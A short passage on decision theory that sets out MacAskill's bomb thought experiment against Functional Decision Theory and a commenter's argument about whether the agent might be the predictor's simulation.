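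MacAskill's most vivid example involves a predictor who uses a simulation. The agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will kill her, and the right box costs $100 to take. The predictor, who is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb there because it forecast that she would choose the right box. If it had forecast that she would choose the left box, it would have left that box empty. According to FDT, she should take the left box, because agents whose procedure does so almost never find a bomb there. MacAskill considers this advice absurd.

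Another commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* thinks the right choice depends on what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty box on the left, an agent who sees a bomb there knows that she is real and should pay the $100. If it saw a bomb too, she can't tell whether she is the simulation. If she cares about the real person, she then has a reason to take the box with the bomb, because if she is the simulation, taking it keeps the bomb out of the real box. If she cares only about her own survival, she should still pay.
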